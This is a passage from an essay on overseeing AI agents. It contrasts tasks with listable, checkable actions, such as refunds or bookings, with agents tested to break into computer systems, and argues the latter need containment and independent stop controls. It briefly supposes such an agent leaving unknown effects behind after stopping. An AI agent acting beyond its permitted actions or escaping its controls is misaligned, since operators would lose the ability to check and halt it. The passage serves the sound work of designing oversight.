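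Each argument is right about a different kind of agent. The car model is a good guide where the operator can list what an agent may do and check what it has done, as with refunds, bookings or invoices. Someone still has to define a new end state for each task, but the same questions apply as for cars. The model is a poor guide for an agent like those OpenAI tested in July, whose task was to find ways into computer systems. Nobody could list that agent's permitted actions in the same detail, and an operator might not learn what it had left behind until long after it stopped. Such an agent needs strong containment and independent stop controls before it starts, because even a good stopping procedure may come too late.
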